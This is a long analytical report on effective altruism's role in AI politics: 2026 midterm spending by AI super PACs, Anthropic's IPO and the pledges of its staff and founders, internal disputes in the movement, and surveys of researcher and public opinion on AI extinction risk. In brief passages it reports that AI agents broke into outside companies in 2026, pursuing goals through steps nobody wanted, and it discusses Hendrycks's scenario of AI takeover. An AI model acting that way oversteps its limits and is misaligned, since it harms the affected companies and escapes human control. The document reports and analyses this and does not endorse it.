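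By one count, AI groups spent $79 million on races for Congress. Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, cites a count by the news site Transformer that puts the total at $72.3 million, with $27.9 million from the industry's camp and $44.4 million from groups favouring regulation. The groups favouring regulation thus spent about 60 per cent more than the accelerationists, who had complained about the doomers' money. However, the $44.4 million includes spending by populist groups that campaigned against data centres, so it doesn't measure effective altruists' money.

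| Race | Industry side (Leading the Future and allies) | Safety side (Public First) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York 12th, Democratic primary | $8.1 million against Alex Bores | About $15 million for Bores | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | – | Graham lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | – | $274,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) | Ricketts won |
| Florida 25th, House | $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (D) | $857,000 for Scott Singer (R) | Moskowitz won |
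| Montana 1st, House | $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R) | – | Flint conceded |

The fight over Bores took more than 40% of what the two networks spent on primaries. Bores had co-written New York's RAISE Act, a law on the safety of frontier AI. Leading the Future wanted to make an example of him, and the industry spent $8 million to defeat him. But the winner, Micah Lasher, also supported regulation and had campaigned on AI safety, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

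After that, Leading the Future spent only about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million unspent. In South Carolina, the Democrat, Annie Andrews, used the industry's support to attack her opponent, whom she called "Data Center Darline". White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, found that the side backed by crypto and AI money had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the next morning. But most of that money came from crypto, so the count is a poor guide to how AI groups did.

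It is also unclear how much AI mattered to voters. They rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, and 56 per cent told an exit poll that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. But more people named other issues, such as corruption and the cost of living, according to *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Democrats also won in a landslide, which would have defeated many of the Republicans that both camps backed, whatever those candidates thought about AI.

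The parties had not split neatly over AI safety law. Public First's Republican arm had backed Ricketts and Singer, and Obernolte's bill came from Trump's party. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) argues that AI decided few votes outside some local contests, but that the new Congress is much more likely to pass strong AI legislation.

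## Disputes inside the movement over Anthropic and the EA name, 2025 to 2026

Canelakes (2026) reports in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that Anthropic's gifts to Public First Action reached $40 million in 2026. That was a tiny fraction of what the company, its founders and its staff had promised to charity by the time its shares began trading on 19 November. The share sale intensified an old argument among effective altruists. Their causes might soon receive more money than ever before, and it would come from a company building the technology many of them feared most.

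### The ties and the money

EA and Anthropic have close personal ties. In AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety points out that Karnofsky is now a strategist at Anthropic, where his wife, Daniela Amodei, is president. Amanda Askell, the philosopher who leads the company's work on the personality of its Claude models, was once married to MacAskill. The largest EA funder, Open Philanthropy (called Coefficient Giving since late 2025), is also linked to Anthropic through its founders, Moskovitz and Tuna. A spokesperson said they moved their stake in the company into an undisclosed nonprofit in 2025 so as not to profit personally, according to Pollard (2026) in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*.

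Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. It had already put 5 per cent of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund. About half its staff also pledge shares to charity through a scheme in which the company matches their pledges, three to one for longer-serving employees and one to one for newer ones. The seven founders say they will give away 80 per cent of their equity. The figures below are Canelakes's, converted to the closing price on 23 November, $87.64.

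| Source | Approximate value | When the money could move |
|---|---|---|
| Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion | No timetable announced |
| Employees' pledges and the company's match | $70 billion | Most holders must wait up to 180 days to sell |
| Founders' pledges | $118 billion | Up to a year for most of their shares |

The largest of these figures is the least certain. In its filing, Anthropic calls the founders' pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and a historian of philanthropy told Pollard that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". In October, Sataua (2026) valued the founders' pledges at nearly $80 billion in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, using the last private share price. d’Ancona (2026), in *Inside the cult of Anthropic*, puts the total from all sources at $390 billion, using the first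 day's opening price of $111.50 and assuming that employees give away half their equity. At the same price, the amounts in the table come to about $334 billion.

Nobody knows how much of the money will go to effective altruist causes. Émile Torres, the critic who helped coin "TESCREAL", calls Anthropic "basically an EA organization" in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (Torres, 2026), and expects the sale to bring the movement billions. Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, suspects that some of the newly rich staff are effective altruists "hiding in plain sight". But staff don't need to be effective altruists to pledge shares, since Anthropic will add up to three more for each one they pledge. At least one founder plans to give to Trump Accounts, a savings programme for American children, which would be a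 low priority for an effective altruist.

Six EA-aligned grantmakers gave out $1.25 billion in 2025, according to Compact's *Misanthropic Altruism*. If even a tenth of the total in the first two rows of the table reached such groups over ten years, they would have about $1.4 billion more a year, enough to more than double their giving.

All this is in shares of one company, Anthropic. Excluding the founders, every $1 fall in the share price costs charity about $1.6 billion, more than the six grantmakers gave in 2025. Employees who pledge shares give up their personal financial stake in the price, but the causes they care about then take on that stake.

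### Carlsmith goes to Anthropic

Joe Carlsmith, who wrote the report on power-seeking AI described earlier, left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in November 2025. He had spent nearly seven years on a team that investigated the beliefs behind the foundation's priorities, and eventually led it. An early summary of the team's hypotheses was "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad". The team wanted thoughtful outsiders to be able to follow the staff's reasoning and say where it went wrong, even if they didn't trust the staff. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) explains that his new job was to help design Claude's character and the written principles behind it.

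The job bears directly on his old worry about the goals of AI systems, since companies mostly shape those goals. Moving from a foundation to Anthropic lets a philosopher help write an AI's principles instead of just publishing papers on what it should value. Anthropic would presumably have hired somebody anyway, so the benefit of his going is the difference between him and the next candidate, who might have worried less about catastrophe. That difference could be large if few people have thought hard about the subject, but outsiders can't easily check it.

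Carlsmith conceded that owning Anthropic shares brought "some ongoing risk of distorting incentives". He planned to keep his finances in a state where he would be comfortable leaving the company or seeing the shares lose value. A reader of the same post on LessWrong asked why he was taking equity at all. The reader argued that someone whose work includes judging Claude's character shouldn't stand to lose a fortune by concluding that a model is unsafe.

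The reader had the stronger argument in this exchange, and the share sale has strengthened it. D’Ancona puts the average employee's wealth at $59 million at the opening price, though the average is misleading because about 600 employees below the founders each held more than $100 million. A $59 million holding lost over $12 million in the first three days of trading. Staff could sell a tenth of their shares on the first day, according to *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (Dina, 2026), so most of their wealth still depended on the share price. People can act against such an incentive, as Jacob Coxon did when he resigned two months before his shares vested. Still, Anthropic could remove much of the problem by paying the people who judge its models in something other than its own shares.

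Carlsmith also showed his post to the communications staff of both organisations before publishing it, though he said he spoke only for himself. A foundation researcher who joins a company can learn things that outsiders can't, but may be less free to discuss them publicly.

Some campaigners had lost patience with trying to influence AI companies from within. *Influence from within on AI doesn't work so bye bye*, an EA Forum post, told supporters of Anthropic that they had once believed the same about OpenAI and "were and are fools". The comparison is partly fair, since the directors who tried to restrain OpenAI in 2023 lost within five days. But people worried about AI risk founded Anthropic and still run it, whereas at OpenAI they held a few board seats. Even so, Anthropic's founders weakened its scaling policy in February 2026, and they now have public shareholders as well.

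One reader replied that they had given $30,000 to PauseAI, partly because of the post author's earlier writing. Another cited a survey in which only 5 per cent of EA Forum users wanted to speed up AI. These replies show that many effective altruists oppose what the companies are doing, but not that anyone inside a company has managed to change it.

### Could the movement oppose Anthropic?

On the day the shares began trading, AI Frontiers published Connor Williams's *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (2026). Williams argues that effective altruists are too entangled with AI companies and too willing to let AI inherit the future, so "humanists" should lead instead.

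The movement could be too close to Anthropic without anyone being corrupt. If a small charity hopes for gifts from Anthropic's staff when they can sell their shares next spring, it has a reason not to demand before then that Anthropic stop training models, even if nobody at Anthropic threatens it. The director of one animal charity told Pollard that effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder. But a hundred donors whose wealth is all in Anthropic shares carry much the same risk as one large donor, a risk that groups relying on FTX discovered in 2022.

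But money from EA donors does not always prevent dissent. In 2024 the political arm of the Center for AI Safety sponsored SB 1047 in a form that Anthropic wanted to weaken, even though much of the centre's known money came from Moskovitz and Tuna, who had a stake in Anthropic. Hendrycks, the centre's director, has since become one of the movement's harshest critics.

Scott Alexander, a blogger popular among rationalists, had already rebutted the cruder charge that AI companies invented the worry about extinction. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026), he cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation. More than half gave at least a 10 per cent chance to human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Williams, however, was complaining about how effective altruists would act on the worry, and people who sincerely fear AI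 can still go easy on a company that employs their friends.

The complaint is most plausible for organisations that expect Anthropic money, and much less plausible for individual members, who don't need to please the company. It will be easier to judge once the shares can be sold. If groups that receive the money keep supporting laws that Anthropic opposes, Williams will have been too pessimistic.

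### Hendrycks on utilitarians and replacement

Two months earlier, Hendrycks had developed the other half of Williams's charge, that the movement is too willing to hand over the future. He criticizes total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome has the greatest sum of wellbeing, no matter whose it is. If AI systems turned out to be sentient, and could get more pleasure from each unit of electricity than people do, a strict total utilitarian would want most resources to go to them. Philosophers have long objected to utilitarianism by imagining a "utility monster" that turns resources into pleasure better than anyone else, and Hendrycks fears that companies could build one.

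He quotes a paper by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom that renames such beings "super-beneficiaries". The paper discusses a compromise that would give them 99.99 per cent of resources and humans the rest. He writes, "AIs get the cosmos and humans get to live in a terrarium."

Hendrycks grants that perhaps none of the utilitarians at AI companies would endorse extinction, but he worries about how they would choose between guaranteeing human survival and preserving the chance of an enormous amount of happiness. If voters decided to limit the power of AI and keep people in charge, employees might be tempted to release systems capable of taking over if they thought that AI would govern better and that human rule would waste most of the future's potential. He therefore calls utilitarianism an "insider threat" and suggests that the government block its influence once AI can do more of the research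 itself.

He is right that some of the movement's calculations give grounds for this worry. Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate of future lives, which includes digital minds, is ten billion times their estimate for people living on Earth. Anyone who simply added up lives would give very little weight to whether those lives included the people on Earth.

But Hendrycks gives thin evidence that such views affect what companies do. He names no decision at any company that a utilitarian changed. He cites a guess by the researcher Andrew Critch that about 10 per cent of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because AI will be morally better, and another 5 per cent because it will be fitter to survive. David Krueger similarly told Canada's parliament that some people in the industry want AI to replace humanity as the next step in evolution, according to openparliament.ca. That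 view is closer to accelerationism than to effective altruism. Hendrycks has also advised xAI, one of Anthropic's competitors.

Effective altruists replied on their Forum, in the comments on *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*. One pointed out that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue arbitrary goals and make nobody happy, human or machine. Even someone who hoped for a universe full of blissful AI systems would therefore have to solve alignment first. This seems to be the best reply, because it gives a total utilitarian the same reason for caution as everybody else for now. They would disagree only if alignment succeeded, which is where Hendrycks's scenario begins.

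Other commenters noted that a utilitarian might doubt that AI systems can feel anything, or fear that they would suffer. Some criticised "Eigenism", the alternative that Hendrycks favours, which weights each being's wellbeing by how closely that being is connected to you. One commenter objected that the theory might justify prejudice, because people often feel more connected to their own sex or race. The same commenter read the paper on Eigenism as giving the family dog about three-quarters of the moral weight of all strangers from other cultures combined.

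The person who started that discussion still thought Hendrycks had described the movement fairly and that members needed an answer ready. They can answer that MacAskill's definition of effective altruism treats wellbeing only as a first approximation to the good, and that a member can reject total utilitarianism. That answer would be more convincing if people shaping the values of AI systems said publicly whether they thought humans should stay in charge. Hendrycks's remedy looks worse than the problem as he has documented it, because it would have a government screen employees for their moral philosophy.

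### Dropping the name

By 2026, many people whom critics called effective altruists no longer used the term. Daniela Amodei and Askell had distanced Anthropic from the movement. Local EA groups had taken neutral names, university groups had become AI safety groups, and people who would once have called themselves effective altruists said they worked on AI safety.

They had some good reasons to distance themselves from the EA name. Bankman-Fried had damaged it, and by September 2026 a memo circulating in the White House used it as an accusation. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) reports that the funding site Manifund recently hired Caroline Ellison, who was convicted over the FTX fraud, "against considerable uproar". A researcher who wants a Republican senator to support safety tests gains nothing by explaining that the hire was someone else's decision.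 For many people, the label was never accurate or no longer is. It would be odd, for example, to tie Askell to the movement because of a former marriage.

Not using the EA label is different, though, from hiding a connection to EA. Politico and the Stanford Review both ran stories based on links between EA donors and people working on AI policy. Most of those links were innocent and many were already public, but each looked more suspicious because it had gone unmentioned. A group loses little by leaving its founders' philosophy out of its leaflets, but if it leaves out its funders, a hostile journalist will eventually report who they are.

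Some effective altruists worry more about what the change does to the people making it. A group might play down extinction to win allies, planning to bring it up once it has influence, but keep putting that off because there is always more influence to gain. It might hire well-connected people who never shared the original aim, until they outnumber those who did. Or its staff might start to care about whatever earns respect in Washington. One widely used introductory course on AI safety assigned a summary of risks that covered discrimination, copyright and malfunctioning cars before any risk that could kill everyone. Some impressive graduates of the course reportedly seemed unaware that existential risk was a concern.

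These are anecdotes, and the broad approach has produced results. California's legislature passed SB 1047, which did not mention extinction, and the employees' letter of July 2026 attracted more than a thousand signatures because its demands were very modest. People who fear hackers, job losses or terrorists can all support testing AI models, and it would be foolish to make them accept longtermism first. But allies may feel used if they are told that a law is about cyberattacks and later learn that its backers mainly wanted to prevent an AI takeover. It seems wiser for organisations to campaign on the reasons they share with their allies and to answer plainly when someone asks about their other reasons.

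### Global health and animals

Other members mind the loss of the original causes more than the loss of the name. *The sad decline of effective altruism*, by someone who joined through Giving What We Can in the late 2000s, describes the early movement as having two simple ideas, that people in rich countries should give to the world's poorest and that they should choose the charity carefully. In this account, the movement then got entangled with cults and wasted years on dead ends.

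*Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, a post based on a memo for a 2025 gathering of the movement's leaders, describes two common attitudes. Some people working on AI safety see effective altruism as a legacy that has done its job and can fade away. Others want it to return to global health, animal welfare and effective giving. The post recommends instead that the movement take on the whole transition to a society with AGI, including the concentration of power, AI-driven persuasion, and the character and welfare of AI systems. This would give the movement a purpose distinct from technical AI safety, but it would do little to satisfy people who joined to buy bednets, and Hendrycks distrusts the work on AI welfare.

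AI has clearly displaced the older causes in career advice, but apparently not in funding. 80,000 Hours, which used to help graduates choose among problems, now concentrates on AI. Pollard reports that Coefficient Giving has directed more than $8 billion since 2014 to global health, animals, AI safety and the movement itself. Open Philanthropy had given $330 million to work on AI risk by 2023, about 4 per cent of that total. This comparison understates AI's share, because it leaves out three years in which spending on AI probably grew. In July 2026, Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion. If the full $1 billion saved lives as cheaply as bednets do, it would prevent about 180,000 children's deaths.

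So the older causes have lost attention and recruits to AI but, on these figures, have kept most of the money. They might even gain from the AI boom, although malaria charities would then also depend on an AI company's share price. Coefficient Giving explained its larger commitment to GiveWell partly by the prospect of "considerably more future funding for this kind of work", and Peter Singer, the philosopher whose writing inspired many effective altruists, called the new wealth a "once-in-a-lifetime" chance to reduce extreme poverty.

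GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households by mobile phone, has spent months preparing for the money and has secured investment to supply many more phones, at about $15 each. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, expects "quite a bit" of new support for animals and has so far connected with a couple of Anthropic employees.

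## How much of the change effective altruism caused

Effective altruists judge a grant by asking what would have happened without it. Campos and Schiff illustrate this with a hypothetical researcher called Alice, who wins a grant to study a question that ten other teams are already working on. If one of those teams would have found the answer anyway, the grant achieved much less than Alice's results suggest. The movement's own influence should be judged the same way, by asking whether officials, scientists and voters would have come to take extinction risk seriously if effective altruism had never existed. If they would have, it also matters when, and whether they would have described the danger in the same way.

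Nobody can rerun the history to find out. Most scholars have studied how the movement works, which gives only part of the answer.

### Studies of the movement

Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, treat the overlapping groups that worry about AI as one "epistemic community", meaning a group that shares values and ways of producing knowledge. They examined its web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. They argue that building the community and producing knowledge reinforce each other. In their example, a student joins a reading group, takes a job at an AI company hoping to reduce the risks, and keeps up with safety research on the community's forums. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which proposes a code of conduct for the field, calls their study an ethnography and draws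 from it a warning about the community's heavy reliance on trust and reputation.

Ahmed and colleagues explain how the effective altruism community holds together better than they explain its effect on people outside it. They say that Bankman-Fried's money helped push the community's ideas into the mainstream in 2022. Some of the money probably did help, since the Center for AI Safety was among the groups he funded, but most of the public attention came after FTX had collapsed.

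*Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* (Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott, 2025) offers more direct evidence of what would have happened without effective altruism. Its part on AI draws on 61 interviews, most of them from 2016 to 2021, with people in effective altruism, AI safety and related circles. A computer science professor said that a better person might spend more time on AI safety, but "if I did, I would stop getting funding". A graduate student had entered the field after thinking about population ethics, the study of how much the lives of possible future people matter. Two interviews prove little, but they suggest that ordinary academic incentives were keeping people out. Without the movement's money and moral arguments, the field would probably have been much smaller when ChatGPT appeared.

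By 2025 AI safety was no longer a small research field. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) reports 2,874 papers purely on AI safety, 2,959 purely on AI ethics and 609 on both in the proceedings of twelve conferences since 2020. About 83 per cent of collaborations stayed within one camp, and 5 per cent of papers supplied more than 85 per cent of the links between the two. The paper says that effective altruism heavily influenced the safety camp, but its collaboration network doesn't test that, because people who study different problems tend to write with different colleagues, whoever pays them. The paper also counts routine engineering work as safety research, such as making systems cope with unfamiliar data.

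Gleiberman's *Effective Altruism: Doing Transhumanism Better* makes the boldest claim, that the movement's leaders and funders use it as a "Trojan horse" to make transhumanism respectable. Even if they had such a plan, it might not have worked. The theory also fits Karnofsky's record badly, since he first heard the argument about AI in 2007 and spent about eight years unconvinced that it deserved money.

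Journalists have usually measured effective altruism's influence by counting personal ties. Nevo, who works on AI security at RAND, told VentureBeat for *The widening web of effective altruism in AI security* that such ties are unsurprising. Effective altruists were until recently one of the main groups working on the subject, he said, so anyone with long experience had probably met some. This is a good reason not to read a conspiracy into the ties, but it is also evidence of influence, because it means few other people were doing the work.

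### What else could explain the change

Press coverage gives a rough timeline. *How apocalypse became a secular as well as religious idea*, an article by two scholars in The Conversation, draws on 9,380 articles published in three leading American newspapers between 1980 and 2023. These articles used the word "apocalypse" or "apocalyptic" and mentioned nuclear war, disease, climate change or AI. The sample left out articles about religion and entertainment. AI was practically absent through 2015 and overtook nuclear war for the first time in 2023.

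In *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, Nerlich (2023) found more than 2,000 English-language articles since 2005 that mentioned both AI and "existential risk", with a clear rise from about 2017. The search is slightly biased towards effective altruists, because Bostrom and his circle made the phrase popular and a story about killer robots might not use it. Even so, many leading voices in the British press came from outside effective altruism, including the astronomer Martin Rees from 2012, the physicist Stephen Hawking from 2014, Musk from 2015 and Hinton in 2023.

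Each possible cause predicts a different pattern.

| Possible cause | What it predicts | How well the record fits |
|---|---|---|
| Effective altruists' money and organising | Concern grows with the grants, first among researchers and officials, and in the movement's vocabulary | Well for research and policy, badly for the sudden rise in the press |
| Visible progress in AI | Concern jumps after impressive new models, even where the movement is weak | Well on timing, but progress doesn't explain the focus on extinction |
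| Eminent scientists | Concern jumps when they speak out | Well in 2023, badly in 2014 |
| Company interests | Warnings follow products and avoid costly limits | Better for the remedies than for the warnings |
| The incidents of 2026 | Concern jumps after July 2026 | Well for the calls to slow down, but they came too late to explain 2023 |
| Science fiction | Concern is old and changes little from year to year | Badly on timing |

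The most useful comparison is between 2014 and 2023. In May 2014 Hawking, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and the Nobel laureate Frank Wilczek wrote in *The Independent* that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction might be "our worst mistake in history". They were at least as famous as the scientists who signed the 2023 statement, yet AI was almost entirely absent from the apocalyptic stories of that year and the next. By 2023 readers had used ChatGPT. Eminent people could apparently get AI risk into the newspapers, but they couldn't keep it there until the technology looked impressive.

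The idea that AI could threaten humanity appeared in science and fiction long before effective altruism. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that a catastrophic "dominance of the machine" was coming nearer. *The Terminator* came out in 1984. Films like it made the danger easy to picture but also easy to mock. According to Nerlich, some tabloids called Cambridge's new centre on existential risk the centre for Terminator studies.

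Companies helped the warnings reach a wider audience. Swoboda and colleagues argue that technology executives are probably prominent because of the power and resources they already have, not because they talk about extinction. If so, reporters would have quoted Altman and Hassabis on AI in 2023 whatever they said, and the question is why they chose to talk about extinction. Campos and Schiff point to the movement's long-standing ties with the companies, and attribute much of the extinction statement's coverage to the executives' signatures.

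Without effective altruism, progress in AI might have produced a different debate. ChatGPT also made people worry about cheating, jobs and misinformation, and politicians could have addressed only those concerns. But groups that effective altruists had funded were ready with a statement to sign, tests for dangerous abilities and people trained to advise ministers. Their influence is clearest in details that few voters know about, such as the safety policies that companies accepted at the Seoul summit.

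These causes are also hard to separate. People in or close to the movement helped DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic raise money, so without it AI progress might also have been slower, leaving less to worry about in 2023. Hinton had no ties to effective altruism, but he signed a statement that the movement's donors had helped make possible. It makes little sense to assign the movement a percentage of the credit when several causes had to work together.

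Most likely, concern about AI extinction risk would have become mainstream without effective altruism, but later and in a different form. If AI had advanced at the same speed, the break-ins of 2026 would probably have forced governments to discuss losing control of it. China's *Qiushi* essay is some evidence of this, since it appeared after those incidents in a country where the movement has little presence. But without effective altruists, the warnings of 2023 would probably have been less about extinction, and governments would have had fewer people able to test AI models by 2026.

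### What AI researchers think

The best-known evidence about expert opinion comes from a repeated survey of AI researchers that Katja Grace runs through the group AI Impacts. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading conferences or in leading journals, and they reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes one question: "What probability do you put on future AI advances causing human extinction" or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species?" Among the 1,321 people who received that version, the median answer was 5 per cent and the mean was 16.2 per cent, raised by a minority who gave very large numbers.

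Grace had quoted a median of 5 to 10 per cent in 2022, so the typical researcher seems not to have become more pessimistic when the subject reached the newspapers. The date by which researchers expected machines to beat humans at every task moved much more. In 2023 they gave it an even chance of happening by 2047, 13 years earlier than a smaller group had estimated the year before. Many experts had apparently thought the danger was real before 2023, but few had said so in public.

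Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, declined to take part in the survey. He told *Scientific American* ("AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks") that many of the questions came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". People who dislike the questions may be less likely to answer, although Grace and colleagues found that most groups responded at similar rates.

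In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked researchers to write down the one thing that worried them most about AI. Only 3 per cent named existential risk. Another 4 per cent named alignment and control, while 11 per cent named malicious use and 9 per cent misinformation. Of the 4,260 researchers in the survey, 87 per cent thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

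O'Donovan and colleagues present the 3 per cent figure as a corrective to the talk of extinction. It does correct the impression that most AI researchers are very worried about extinction, but it doesn't contradict Grace's figures, because someone can put the chance of extinction at 5 per cent and still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening. Their sample also has a weakness, since they used answers from about 4 per cent of the 99,516 people they invited. Grace's team got answers from about 14 per cent of those it invited.

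O'Donovan's study came out in March 2026, but the researchers it surveyed had answered in the summer of 2024, two years before AI agents broke into outside companies. More recent estimates come from individuals who chose to speak, so they are weak evidence of what the average researcher thinks. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists several. Evan Hubinger, the head of alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 per cent. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and DeepMind, said about 50 per cent without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70 per cent within three years if nobody regulated AI or coordinated a slowdown.

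In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) put Grace's survey question to 241 AI models and notes that their answers probably reflect their training data, including published polls of experts. People who ask a chatbot about the danger may therefore be getting the survey's results secondhand.

### What the public thinks

Pollsters asked Americans about three different things in autumn 2026. Forlini reported the Politico figure below. The Quinnipiac figure appears in Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026), and the last figure is from AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026).

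| Poll | View | Share of Americans |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, September | Somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |
| Politico, September | AI poses at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity | 63% |
| AP-NORC, October | AI is developing too fast | 64% |

The Quinnipiac figure includes people who are only "somewhat" concerned that AI "could" threaten survival, and people can feel that way while thinking the chance is small. The Politico figure counts only people with a stronger opinion, though "moderate" means different things to different people. The AP-NORC figure doesn't directly measure concern about extinction, since someone who fears for their job or dislikes data centres could easily agree. Only 8 per cent told AP-NORC that AI was developing too slowly, so accelerationists have persuaded very few people.

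Most Americans who worry about AI almost certainly didn't knowingly get that concern from effective altruists. The research group Rethink Priorities estimated in 2022 that well under a tenth of American adults had heard of the movement. The FTX trial and the White House's attacks on the movement have presumably raised that figure, but it would have to be many times higher to match the share who worry about AI. The movement could still have reached them indirectly, through scientists, executives and reporters whose work it supported. The White House's attacks don't seem to have calmed fears of AI, which is what one would expect if few voters connected the movement with those fears.

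### Were effective altruists right early?

Many effective altruists feel vindicated, and they have a strong case on the speed of AI progress. In 2016, when few governments or companies were planning for transformative AI, Karnofsky gave it at least a 10 per cent chance of arriving within 20 years. By July 2026, more than a thousand employees of the leading AI companies were warning that their employers might be close to automating AI research.

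A forecast of 10 per cent is hard to call right or wrong. If transformative AI arrives by 2036, Karnofsky's minimum will have been ten times a sceptic's 1 per cent, but only a fifth of another forecaster's 50 per cent. His main achievement was to take the possibility seriously enough to act on it. The movement was also confident in other judgements, including its trust in Bankman-Fried, so its success on AI doesn't prove that its judgement is good in general.

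The people who worried early about AI were less accurate about how it would develop. Yudkowsky's institute expected a sudden jump, and Karnofsky expected powerful AI to work as a tool, not an agent. The break-ins of 2026 fit the old prediction that a system pursuing a goal will take steps nobody wanted, but they don't show that such a system would try to seize power or could succeed. The prediction of extinction remains untested.

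Even accurate early warnings may have brought the danger closer if they encouraged people to start AI companies. They also led donors to train the people who now test models for governments. Whether the good outweighs the harm depends on how much earlier the AI race began because of the warnings and how much the safety work reduces the risk, and nobody has measured either.

Campos and Schiff contrast efforts to prevent an AI catastrophe with environmentalism, where campaigners can check whether the water is cleaner. People trying to prevent a single unprecedented disaster get no such feedback, and if it never happens they can't easily tell whether they prevented it. The organisation that runs LessWrong closed one of its main programmes because its leaders could not tell whether the programme had made AI safer or sped up its development.
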